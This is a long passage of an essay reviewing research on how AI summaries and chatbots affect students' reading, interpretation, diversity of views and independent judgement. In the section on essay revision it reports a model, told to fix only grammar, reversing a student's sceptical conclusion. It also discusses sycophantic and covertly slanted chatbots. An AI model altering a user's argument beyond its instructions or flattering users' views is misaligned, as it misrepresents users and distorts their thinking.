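Recalling the dates of a strike is very different from interpreting an author's argument. The experiment closest to testing interpretation used poems. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 American adults online to do close reading, which means explaining how the details of a text create its meaning. The participants worked on three poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B", in which a Black student writes an assignment for his white teacher.

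Everyone first read each poem alone, then picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective, and a feature of the style, and explained in two or three sentences what each contributed. One group did this without help, a second could see one interpretation by GPT-4o while they wrote, and a third could see three. Trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

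The quality of people's interpretations averaged 1.65 when they worked alone, 2.52 when they saw one AI interpretation, and 2.25 when they saw three. GPT-4o's own answers scored 4. Seeing one interpretation also made people enjoy the poems more and feel more confident about interpreting them, but seeing three had neither effect. One participant who saw three said of the AI's answer that "there was not anything else for me to say".

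GPT-4o's interpretations stayed on the screen while participants wrote, and in about 15% of cases, participants who saw one interpretation submitted an answer that matched it completely. Graders scored only the written answers, so they couldn't separate the participants' thinking from GPT-4o's. The scores therefore don't establish that AI makes people better interpreters.

Two answers about Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", which compares love to a creek in flood, show how a reworded AI interpretation can score higher than a reader's own. GPT-4o had chosen the phrase "dangerous banks" and explained it as a metaphor for the risks and boundaries of a relationship. One participant chose the same phrase, reworded the explanation and scored 4 for interpretation. Another chose "every scruple" and wrote that the water sweeps away doubts as well as objects, which makes love feel unstoppable. That answer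 borrowed only its opening wording from the AI and scored 2, but a teacher would learn more from it about what the student made of the poem.

Some of the improvement may be real. Participants whose answers shared relatively few words with the single AI interpretation still averaged 2.30, well above the 1.65 of people working alone. Zhi and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned from the AI's example what a good answer looks like. But "relatively few" meant up to about 57% of the words, including common ones such as "the", so these answers could still contain borrowed ideas. The researchers didn't test participants on a new poem without AI, because they were studying people who read for pleasure.

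There is also little harm in adopting someone else's reading of a phrase in a poem, such as "dangerous banks", but a student who adopts an AI's reading of a contested argument, such as an essay on rent control, may reject a case that the author never made.

### Stronger and weaker readers

An AI summary should help students more if they would have understood the text poorly without it. The experiments partly support this. Fu and colleagues describe earlier research in which Etkin and others gave students AI summaries, outlines or chatbots to support their reading. The tools helped lower-performing students, but higher-performing students may have done worse.

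AI helps some students considerably. One undergraduate in the eight-week study, who had dyslexia, found it useful that ChatGPT broke readings down and gave examples of the definitions. The same student also admitted to putting whole readings into AI for classes that didn't matter to them and barely trying to understand the result. Whether this student used AI to understand a difficult text or to avoid it depended on how much they cared about the class.

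Other results don't fit a simple division between weak and strong students. In Karell and colleagues' second experiment, AI summaries improved recall at all levels of education, income and digital skill. At Middlebury, AI access mostly raised scores in the middle of the range and left the lowest and highest largely unchanged. The Middlebury students were academically strong, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4, but they knew almost nothing about the topics. How much a student already knows about the subject may therefore matter more than general ability.

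The poetry readers wrote better interpretations when they could see AI interpretations, whether or not they had taken a college humanities course. But seeing a single AI interpretation raised enjoyment and confidence only among those who hadn't taken a course, and seeing three lowered confidence among those who had. One humanities course is a rough measure of expertise, and a trained critic might have reacted differently.

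Summaries of contested material, like any overview, most easily mislead the readers they help most. A student who can't follow the rent control essay unaided would struggle to notice that three of the summary's five bullets cover a point the author was conceding. A stronger reader could notice this, but only if she read the essay.

### Why the results differ

The experiments compared AI with different things and measured different abilities:

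| Study | Kind of AI help | Compared with | What people had to do | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Chatbot alongside the text | Taking notes | Recall and infer after three days | Worse |
| Klopukh | Study guide after reading | Re-reading | Answer questions on memory and comprehension | No better |
| Melumad and Yun | AI summary | Web links | Write advice | Worse |
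| Contractor and Reyes | Optional AI, plus a reading and the web | A reading and the web | Take a test and write an essay a week later | Slightly better |
| Karell and colleagues | AI-written history | Blog post or Wikipedia | Recall facts | Better |
| Zhi and colleagues | AI interpretation on screen | Working alone | Interpret a poem with the AI's answer in view | Better |

Some of the disagreement comes from what AI help is compared with. It can be worse than taking notes but no worse than reading a passage twice. A student who would otherwise have taken careful notes on an essay is probably worse off switching to a chatbot, but one who wouldn't have opened the essay will usually learn something even from a slanted summary.

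But two of the experiments compared AI with web search and got opposite results. One likely reason is that Melumad and Yun's participants had a summary instead of sources, whereas the Middlebury students had AI as well as a reading and the rest of the web. The Middlebury students also had a fixed time to work and little else to do. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory may use AI to finish sooner. They cite research on Chinese secondary pupils in which AI users who spent as long on their homework as other pupils got similar exam results, and the losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest.

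Fu and colleagues' undergraduates were more like the pupils who finished quickly. They gave saving time as their main reason for using AI, and most did no more than the assignment required. The gains at Middlebury may therefore show what AI can do for students who put in the time, rather than its effect on most students when they are busy.

The results also depend on the test. AI did best when people had to recall facts that the AI text was written to include, or could look at the AI's answer as they wrote. It did worse when they had to produce something of their own from memory. Broader reviews show the same pattern. *The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews from 2025 that found generally positive effects of AI on students' achievement. In one of them, the effects were strongest for knowledge and skills, and smaller and more fragile for autonomy and agency.

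None of the tests asked people to state the case of an author they disagreed with in terms the author would accept. The student needs that kind of understanding before he can judge the rent control essay, and his five bullets prepare him poorly for it. With them he could pass a quiz on how landlords respond to rent caps, but he would struggle to explain why someone who knows all of that still supports the caps.

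## Do students who use the same AI end up with similar views?

People who let an AI do much of their writing produce essays that are more alike than those of people who write alone. Whether their opinions also become more alike is much less certain, because researchers have mostly compared what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards.

A class can lose the disagreements worth discussing even as every essay becomes clearer and better argued. Suppose six students rate their support for rent control at 1, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 7, then read the same AI summary and rate it again at 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Nobody has changed sides and the average is still 4, but the standard deviation has fallen from 2.1 to 0.8. Before they read the summary, 8 of the 15 possible debate pairs were at least three points apart, and now none are. Even the two students who stayed at 4 no longer have a classmate who strongly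 disagrees with them.

### Three measures of similarity

Ratings measure how far apart students' opinions are, but not why students hold them. Two students who both answer 6 may still disagree about a lot if one distrusts landlords and the other wants to preserve neighbourhoods.

Counting distinct arguments gets closer to the reasons. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and by models on the same disputed questions. They called an argument unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlapped with it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so they calculated how often each argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size. If d other writers in a group of n make the same argument, the chance that a sample of m essays containing it includes no match is

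C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, each has a C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 50% chance of seeming unique in a sample of five. The group's unique rate is the average of these chances. The measure depends on where the judge draws the line between two arguments and two versions of one. It also counts a silly argument as highly as a good one, and can't show whether the writer believes either.

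The most common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers like those with which Alessa and colleagues compared the meaning of summaries and their sources. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This method is quick enough to use on thousands of essays, but the score reflects topic and tone as well as position. "Rent caps protect tenants" and "rent caps do not protect tenants" can score as very similar, while two students who agree may score as very different because one writes about Berlin and the other about her grandmother.

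Wording is an even worse guide to opinion. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 US college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later applicants used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied, within each essay and between essays. A researcher who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that applicants were becoming more individual. Raters made a similar mistake when they judged the later essays more creative.

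The before-and-after comparison can't show which applicants used AI, but three controlled experiments produced the same pattern. The changes were largest among applicants from minority groups. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites related research in which AI assistance moved people from different cultures towards a Western writing style. But neither result shows that students' opinions converged, because a personal statement doesn't take a side on a disputed question.

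### Essays written with and without AI

Few experiments ask students to take a position on a disputed question and then compare their positions. The nearest ones mostly use adults.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had online participants write one argumentative and one creative essay, with about five minutes for each. One of the argumentative prompts asked what students should learn at school. Some people wrote alone, some had one chatbot that commented on their drafts, and some had two chatbots with different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence. The researchers extracted the key points from the essays of the 247 people who completed both tasks properly and compared the embeddings of those points.

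| | Writing alone | One chatbot | Two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in essay quality (five-point scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Using one chatbot improved the essays and made their ideas slightly more alike. The increase in similarity was statistically significant but tiny, about 5% of the distance between the unaided score and a perfect match. Using two chatbots left similarity almost unchanged, although the difference between one chatbot and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The similarity scores combine the argumentative and creative essays, so they don't show whether the arguments alone converged.

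Those chatbots gave feedback of no more than 50 words at a time, but Abdulhai and colleagues let people use AI however they liked. They asked 100 American adults to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays were as varied as those of the people without access. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, away from everyone else's. Heavy users were 1.69 times as likely as people without AI to write an essay that took no side.

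The experiment randomized who could use the AI, but not how heavily they used it. People with no strong views about money may have been more willing to let the AI write for them, and would have written neutral essays anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues also think the neutral essays failed to convey what their writers believed. If so, the views in a class could be as varied as ever, but the teacher wouldn't see that variety in the essays.

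Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids the problem of self-selection. It used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. The researchers had three models revise the first drafts using the same feedback. All three models changed the essays in much the same direction and more than the students had, whereas the students' changes were slight and went in different directions. Some of the similarity between the models' changes must be stylistic, because they made the writing more formal and removed many of the pronouns.

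But the models sometimes changed the argument too. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. The researchers told Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the comparison and added that America should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages". A student who pasted in a sceptical draft and skimmed the result might hand in a more favourable essay without changing his mind.

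*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and student essays, is much weaker evidence. Its 54 participants worked in three groups, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using neither. Each participant wrote one essay per session for three sessions, on topics from American college entrance tests such as happiness and philanthropy. Essays written without tools differed from one another more than those in the other groups. By the third session, the ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting.

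People who used the search engine also converged. Many of their philanthropy essays focused on homelessness, and Kosmyna and colleagues suspect this was because of what search engines rank highly. Any source that a whole class consults can have this effect.

In *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that *Your Brain on ChatGPT* needed about 159 participants. Some of the study's comparisons between topics rest on two to four essays per group, and one figure includes a group that doesn't match the study's design. Stanković and colleagues also could not tell whether the researchers had properly corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. The study's finding about similarity agrees with the other experiments, but I would give it little weight by itself.

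A larger body of research covers creative work. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that people who used AI produced more similar ideas, designs and texts than people who worked alone. The effect was strongest when they had to propose solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Many essay questions on contested readings are similar, although a proposal to improve public transport need not reveal the writer's values.

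### Why the essays converge

Students answering the same question will give overlapping answers even without help, which is one reason Kumar and colleagues' unaided writers already had a similarity score of 0.735. But the people with chatbots had the same prompts, so a shared assignment can't explain why their score was higher.

A better explanation is that models give similar answers. Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from the Boston Review, then asked five models from different companies the same questions. They reduced each model's answers to one representative main argument and counted how many were unique.

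| Share that is unique | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons for the same main argument, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |

In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Among the other seven, one discussed religious purification and another thought that cultures define cleanliness differently. In debates with two clear sides, the models also took strong positions less often, in 63.4% of their essays compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

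The gap would probably be smaller in a classroom. Editors invite contributors partly because they disagree with one another, whereas thirty students who have taken the same course may make only a few different arguments. The models' figures also measure agreement between different models, not how much one model's answers vary from student to student. They do suggest that a class wouldn't gain much variety if half of it switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

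Training may contribute to this. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including two of the kind that developers train on human preferences and then use to train chatbots. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments over essays with rare ones, although for essays written by people, one evaluator's preference could have been due to chance. A student might lose marks for an unusual argument if a teacher used such an evaluator for grading.

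Students' views may also converge because they ask the AI the same question. Black Enterprise's *From Debate To Copy and Paste* (2026) reports that a Yale student saw a classmate type the professor's question about a reading into an AI during a seminar. "Everyone now kind of sounds the same," the Yale student said. If several students do this, they will probably bring similar answers to the discussion.

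More personal requests should therefore make the answers more varied, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they do, somewhat. The researchers gave a model the main argument, background and tone of individual human writers. Among writers with the same main argument, 18.4% of the model's supporting reasons were unique. That is about twice the rate when the model was given only the question, but less than half the human rate. So two students who tell a chatbot in their own words why they support rent control may still get many of the same reasons back.

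None of these experiments tested summaries of a single reading, which may be even more alike than the essays because the text limits what a model can reasonably include. If all the students ask for the key points of the rent control essay, most could get a list that leads with housing supply.

### When AI adds to a discussion

Using the same AI could also push students' opinions apart. If the model is sycophantic, it may give a student who mentions that he dislikes rent control more support for his view, and do the same for a classmate who favours it. Their ratings of the policy could then diverge, even if students on the same side ended up giving the same reasons.

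AI can also give individual students more viewpoints to consider. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US electoral college. Another model then scored each essay from 1 to 5 on how many viewpoints it considered and how well. The average rose from 1.62 to 1.97 when the prompt only asked for improvements, and to 3.43 when it asked for a stronger structure with counterarguments and rebuttals. The scores did not become more uniform under any of the prompts.

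This is weaker evidence of diversity than it looks, because the score doesn't measure whether different essays contain different viewpoints. If the model added the same defence of small states to every essay on the electoral college, each essay would consider more views, but the essays would become more alike. A script also made all the revisions, so no student had the chance to reject a counterargument or think of another.

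Inoshita and colleagues did find strong convergence in how well the parts of an essay fitted together. The variance in those scores fell by between 68% and 78%, largely because the weakest essays caught up with the best, a change few teachers would regret.

How much AI adds depends on what the class would have thought of without it. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced about half of the human writers' distinct main arguments. It nearly always missed some of the more unusual ones, but 40% to 52% of its arguments matched none of theirs. In the cleanliness debate, one new argument was that Americans are careful at home and careless in public.

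A single AI answer about rent control could be a poor substitute for the six different arguments a class would have produced on its own. But in a class where everyone's parents rent and everyone supports caps for the same reason, a chatbot that mentions people who can't find a flat would add an objection nobody in the room had thought of, even if it gave every student the same one.

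## Does the ability to judge weaken when the AI is taken away?

When a chatbot supplies an objection nobody in the class had thought of, it improves that day's discussion but may leave the students less able to find the next objection themselves. Researchers can tell whether that has happened only by looking at work the students do later without the chatbot.

### The test that capacity loss requires

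A proper test might begin in September, with every first-year politics student reading the rent control essay without AI and writing a page about it. The researchers would then pick half the seminar groups at random to use AI summaries with each week's contested reading, while the other half read without them. In February, several weeks after the summaries stop, everyone would read an unfamiliar essay on drug policy, again without AI. Graders who don't know who used AI would then score the students' reasons, their account of the author's case and their response to new evidence.

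The new topic matters because a student might remember the rent control debate well and still struggle with drug policy. The delay separates a lasting change from the awkwardness of working without a familiar tool. The September essays show whether anyone got worse. If both groups improve and the AI group improves less, its students haven't lost an ability, but they have missed some of the practice that builds it, which teachers may mind just as much.

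The test would be hard to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, the researchers would need about 390 students in each group. They would need more if they assigned whole seminars rather than individual students, because students who share a teacher tend to resemble one another. They would also have to keep AI away from a comparison group that already uses it.

Nobody has tested this yet. *The calculator analogy* notes that language models are too new for studies of their long-term effects on students. Most of the closest experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, and nearly all used questions with right answers.

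### Losing the AI partway through

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which American adults had an AI assistant for most of a task and then lost it. One used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other answered them alone. Both groups then answered three more without AI. The 85 people in the AI group got 76% of these right, compared with 89% for the 83 people who had worked alone throughout (d = 0.42).

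The AI group also skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the other group. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips, because nobody could have read the text that fast. So roughly half of the 13-point gap comes from questions that people didn't seriously attempt. This part of the gap looks more like a loss of willingness than of ability, and participants had little reason to persist because there was no penalty for wrong answers. A student in an exam would probably try harder.

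The other two experiments, which used fractions, show how easily the choice of whom to exclude can exaggerate such a gap. In the first, people who had been given AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74% (d = 0.45). But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and AI users could reach three by copying answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers based exclusions on that test. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% (d = 0.20).

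How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which never had AI and solved 77%. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89%, although they had practised in the same way as the comparison group, so they were presumably keener or better at fractions in some way that the short test had missed. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen to begin with.

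Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. A student used to getting each week's assigned essay as five bullet points might then find twenty pages unreasonable. A term of AI summaries could plausibly weaken students' reading in this way, but the study's sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final questions followed immediately. It is not known whether the effect fades within an hour or builds up over a year.

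### Repeating the AI's mistakes

A student might also keep an AI's slant after he stops using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this by showing people simulated tissue samples of dark and light cells and asking whether each patient had an invented disease. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light.

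In the first experiment, 169 psychology students each classified 60 samples, and half of the students had advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for 50 samples and wrong for the 10 in which the two colours were split 40 to 60 in one particular direction. Students with the advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of those 10 samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it (d = 0.59).

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without advice. In the third, with 197 people, one group had the AI's help for the first 40 samples and then worked alone, while the other group worked alone first and then had help. The table shows the error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

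| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's mistakes after its advice stopped. In the third experiment, they made them nearly as often as when it was advising them, although 81% said they had noticed errors in the advice. Doing the task well on their own first did not protect people either, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began advising them. This suggests that asking students to think before they consult an AI may not protect them, although classifying 40 pictures commits a person to much less than writing down an opinion and the reasons for it.

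The second and third experiments also included five samples split exactly 50 to 50, for which the rule gave no answer and the AI gave no advice. These samples are the study's closest equivalent to contested material. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of them in line with its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not used it. In the third, the figures were 74% for people who had already used the AI and 53% for people who had not yet done so.

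Once the AI was gone, the participants still classified nearly all the other kinds of sample correctly, so they hadn't become worse at the task in general. Vicente and Matute think the participants may have learned a new rule from the AI's advice, or may have needed time to start looking carefully again. If they learned a new rule, the result is evidence that a slant can persist rather than evidence of capacity loss. Similarly, a student who reads ten AI summaries that treat moral arguments as questions about costs might then look for the costs in an essay he reads alone.

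That extrapolates a long way from an experiment on counting coloured cells. An essay contains much more that could contradict a bad habit, and a classmate may object. But these participants could have caught every error just by looking, whereas nothing in the rent control essay shows a student that he has given housing supply too much weight. Vicente and Matute refer to long-term influence, but they tested it right after the advice stopped.

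### Longer use and later tests

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which high school pupils practised maths with a GPT-4 tutor, either a plain chatbot or a version designed to support learning instead of simply handing over answers. According to *AI时代，大学如何倒逼学生夺回“思考主权”* (Fan Xiaoli, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a conference about AI in education, pupils with AI scored 48% higher than pupils without it, but after losing the AI they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it.

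The guarded tutor did much less harm. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes it as largely avoiding the harm, while Liu and colleagues describe it as partly reducing the harm. So the harm depended on what the AI did for the pupils, not just on whether they had one.

This is probably the best evidence that AI help can leave school pupils less able to work alone, but it doesn't show that their ability fell. The comparison group spent the same lessons practising, so the gap could appear even if every pupil improved. Maths practice also differs from reading an essay, because copying the solution to an equation skips nearly all of the exercise, while a student who reads a summary of the rent control essay can still argue with it.

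Barcaui (2025) tested students after a longer delay. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse than others in that study on a test some weeks later. Barcaui attributed this to their skipping the effortful parts of studying, such as taking notes and quizzing themselves. In the Middlebury experiment, by contrast, students who had used AI did slightly better unaided after a week. Both studies measured what students remembered or could say about material they had already studied, but a student can forget most of a course and still be good at analyzing a new argument.

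### Which way the influence runs

None of these experiments covers a whole degree, so some researchers have compared students who already differ in how much they use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 299 science, technology, engineering and maths students at five North American universities how far they agreed with statements about their trust in AI, their use of it and their habits of thought. Those who used AI more reported less reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), less critical thinking and less need for understanding (wanting to know why something works, not just that it does).

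Heavier AI use was strongly linked to less reflection. In the researchers' model, a student one standard deviation above average in AI use would be 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection, 0.41 below in critical thinking and 0.21 below in need for understanding. Heavier users also trusted AI more. The researchers see a possible cycle in which students rely on AI, think less and so rely on it more.

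But the influence could run only the other way, from students' thinking habits to their AI use, which is called reverse causation. Imagine 100 students, half of whom enjoy working through an argument. If 10 of those 50 and 40 of the others become heavy AI users, only 20% of the heavy users will enjoy argument, compared with 80% of the light users. A survey would find a large difference between the two groups even though AI had changed nobody. Choudhuri and colleagues drew their model with arrows running from trust to use and from use to thinking. The statistics estimate how strong those links are, but they don't show which way the influence runs. The researchers acknowledge that a single survey can show only an association, and recommend following students over time.

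Exam results are more objective than questionnaires, but comparisons between AI users and non-users face the same difficulty, because a pupil who finds reading hard has more reason to ask for a summary and would have tended to score lower anyway. Fan Xiaoli reports a conference speaker's finding from PISA 2025, an international test of 15-year-olds, that pupils who used AI to summarise texts, write or do research scored about 20 points lower than those who didn't, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) describes a larger gap in a study of 26,000 Chinese students.

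### Asking students about their own thinking

Students' own assessments of the effect are often positive. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (Fan and Liu, 2026) surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025. 56% said AI had improved their independent thinking, 26% said it had made it worse and 18% had noticed no change. Their subjects are closer to contested reading than those in the North American survey, though nearly half the students studied education and only about 9% studied literature, history or sociology.

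I put little weight on either the 56% or the 26%. To answer accurately, a student has to know how well he would be thinking now if he had taken the same course without AI. He can't observe that, so he is likely to go by how the work feels. About 96% of the same students said AI had made their learning more efficient, and someone who finishes his readings quickly and comes to class with something to say may well feel that he is thinking better. The English history pupils made a similar mistake when they rated their chatbot above taking notes.

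People often misjudge this kind of ability in themselves, even when AI isn't involved. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a summary for Chinese readers of a September 2026 report in *Nature*, describes research in which 63% of young Filipino students were confident that they could recognise fake news, but only 26% could. Assessing your own thinking also takes judgement, so a student whose judgement had weakened might be slower than others to notice.

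Reports of harm deserve the same caution. In a global survey of more than 8,000 students that Zhang Jiaxin also describes, about 20% of AI users said they found problems harder to solve without AI. Some may have lost an ability, but others may have read that AI makes people stupid, or may dislike going back to a slower method.

### What the positive averages measure

Pooled results look much better for AI. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, in which students who used language models generally made moderate to large gains in achievement, and moderate gains in higher-order reasoning and in autonomy as learners. These results suggest that AI doesn't usually damage students' ability to think for themselves.

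How strange this is depends on whether the students took the tests without AI. If a student writes an essay with a chatbot and gets a higher mark for reasoning, some of the reasoning may be the chatbot's. The review doesn't separate results from tests taken with AI from those taken without it, so its averages can't rule out a loss that appears only when students work alone. Most of the experiments were also short, often lasting only weeks, and had no follow-up.

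The unaided tests that Contractor and Reyes reviewed showed a small average gain, so the losses in Bastani and colleagues' experiment aren't typical of AI help. But these tests, too, covered subjects that people had been learning with AI. They don't show whether a year of AI summaries would leave a student better or worse at reading the next essay alone.

A newer meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), found that the length of a study made no significant difference to its results. This is mildly reassuring, because longer studies should have shown smaller gains if AI steadily weakened students' abilities. But if most of the studies were as short as those in the earlier reviews, even the longer ones may have ended before any loss became visible.

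Calculators raised similar worries in the 1970s, but *The calculator analogy* finds no evidence that they caused a general decline in mathematical skill. Pupils who practised with calculators and then took tests without them showed little gain and no loss in skill. Those who had calculators during both practice and tests did consistently better.

The precedent is encouraging, but a calculator takes over less of the work. The pupil still decides which numbers to multiply and what the result means. A chatbot can suggest what question to ask of the rent control essay, set out the arguments on each side and write the conclusion, so a student can hand over the equivalent decisions too.

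### One ability or many?

Education Next's *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* cites a national survey of American faculty in which 90% thought AI would diminish students' critical thinking, although its writer blames educators instead. A survey of expectations can't show whether the teachers are right. They see plenty of weak AI-written essays, but they rarely see how the same students would have written without AI.

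According to Zhang Jiaxin, the *Nature* report treats the question as unsettled because the tools differ, the results conflict and there are too few rigorous long-term studies. The report quotes Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, who argues that learning comes from mental work, which is usually effortful, and that AI removes the effort. It also quotes Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton, who says that methods that feel slow, such as summarising a text from memory, usually lead to better understanding than passive reading or asking an AI.

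Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist at the Open University of the Netherlands, doubts that critical thinking is a general skill. He thinks it depends on knowledge of the subject, much as a good neurologist may not be able to help a heart patient. Thomas Nygren, of Uppsala University, also thinks that better critical thinking takes years of accumulated knowledge.

If there is no general ability to judge arguments, heavy AI use in politics might leave a student weak at judging arguments there but no worse at it in history, where he does his own reading. In that case, the drug policy essay in February would also be a fair test only if both groups knew roughly the same amount about drugs. A student who had picked up more facts from a year of AI summaries might judge the essay better than a classmate who had practised harder on fewer readings, because he would know enough to see what it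 left out.

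## Is an AI's framing different from a teacher's or a textbook's?

Before chatbots, someone else usually decided what a student noticed in a reading. A lecturer who assigns an essay on rent control in a week titled "Why are there so few homes?" suggests what the essay is about before anyone opens it. The same students would read it differently under the title "Who gets to stay?" The lecturer also chose this essay over others and will open the seminar with the question that interests her most.

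Textbooks and study guides frame their subjects too. The education writer Wexler (2024) points out that students have relied on guides such as Cliff's Notes for decades, often instead of reading the text. She also describes a school district that used different versions of its history texts for different reading levels. The version for stronger readers might refer to "the founders of our nation", while the one for weaker readers had Ben Franklin starting the nation.

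On this view, an AI summary only replaces one frame with another, and sometimes the new one is better. A teacher has one education and one set of political views, and students have a reason to go along with her because she marks their essays. The experiments on opinion shift show that slanted AI text can change readers' opinions, but they don't answer this objection, because a slanted lecture might have changed those opinions just as much. Even the comparison between GPT-4o's histories and Wikipedia was between two frames.

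Human-made materials aren't reliably fair either. *Political impartiality in schools*, the official guidance for schools in England, gives the example of an online resource on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that quotes politicians from both sides. The resource cuts some of the quotations so heavily that they misrepresent the speakers, and some of what it presents as fact is one side's view of the region's history.

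Wexler thinks people who write study guides can still judge better than an AI what is worth including. She bought what she took to be an AI-written workbook on her own book about education, and found in it a promise to deepen her understanding of "Marriage". Newer models should make fewer mistakes like that. She also complained that the workbook had reduced her stories about real classrooms to dry key points, and she feared that sceptical teachers would reject her argument in that form. This complaint would apply even to an accurate summary. A student who read only the key points of the case for rent control could dismiss it for the same reason.

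### What changes when an AI does the framing

Students in one class already share their teacher's framing, so widespread use of the same few AI models would mainly reduce differences between classes. Forty lecturers who teach the rent control essay will lean in different directions, and their students can later correct one another. If all those students read summaries from a few models with the same slant, fewer of them will know what the summaries left out. Different models make similar arguments, so this worry is reasonable, but a national textbook could have the same effect.

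Students also get to know their teachers over a term, so they may notice that a lecturer explains everything by supply and demand, and allow for it. A chatbot's answers have patterns too, but a student who asks it about a different subject each week may find them harder to spot. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, users of the covertly slanted chatbot were only slightly more likely than others to call it biased. Nobody seems to have tested whether students are better at noticing a teacher's slant than a chatbot's.

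A teacher can also correct a slant she hears. The English guidance recommends that a teacher stay in the room whenever an outside speaker presents, and schools remain responsible for what the speaker tells pupils. In one of its examples, a speaker on global trade promises a balanced talk and then promotes privatisation and deregulation. The school doesn't have to stop the talk, but it may hold a follow-up lesson on the opposing views. If thirty students each ask a chatbot three questions at home, they get ninety answers that their teacher doesn't see, and she may not know that any need correcting.

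A good teacher also adapts to the class, but not in the way a chatbot adapts to its user. In *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, Reinhardt (2016) draws on her experience teaching civics to describe four kinds of class. If students already disagree, the teacher only needs to moderate. If they are hostile to one another, she has to enforce rules. If they all agree, she should introduce the missing views. If they are bored, she may provoke them with an opinion, not necessarily her own, and explain why later.

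A sycophantic chatbot does the opposite of what Reinhardt recommends for a class that agrees. Even a non-sycophantic chatbot normally receives only one student's questions, so it can't detect that all his classmates share his view.

An AI's framing could be easier to challenge than a teacher's. A student may be too embarrassed to tell his lecturer, in front of twenty people, that her account of the essay seems one-sided, or to ask for a third time what a premise is. He can raise both points with a chatbot in private, at any hour. But students seldom seem to do this. The English history pupils hardly ever questioned the AI's trustworthiness, and the undergraduates in Fu and colleagues' study rarely asked AI to help them evaluate a reading.

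### Learning a bias from an AI or from people

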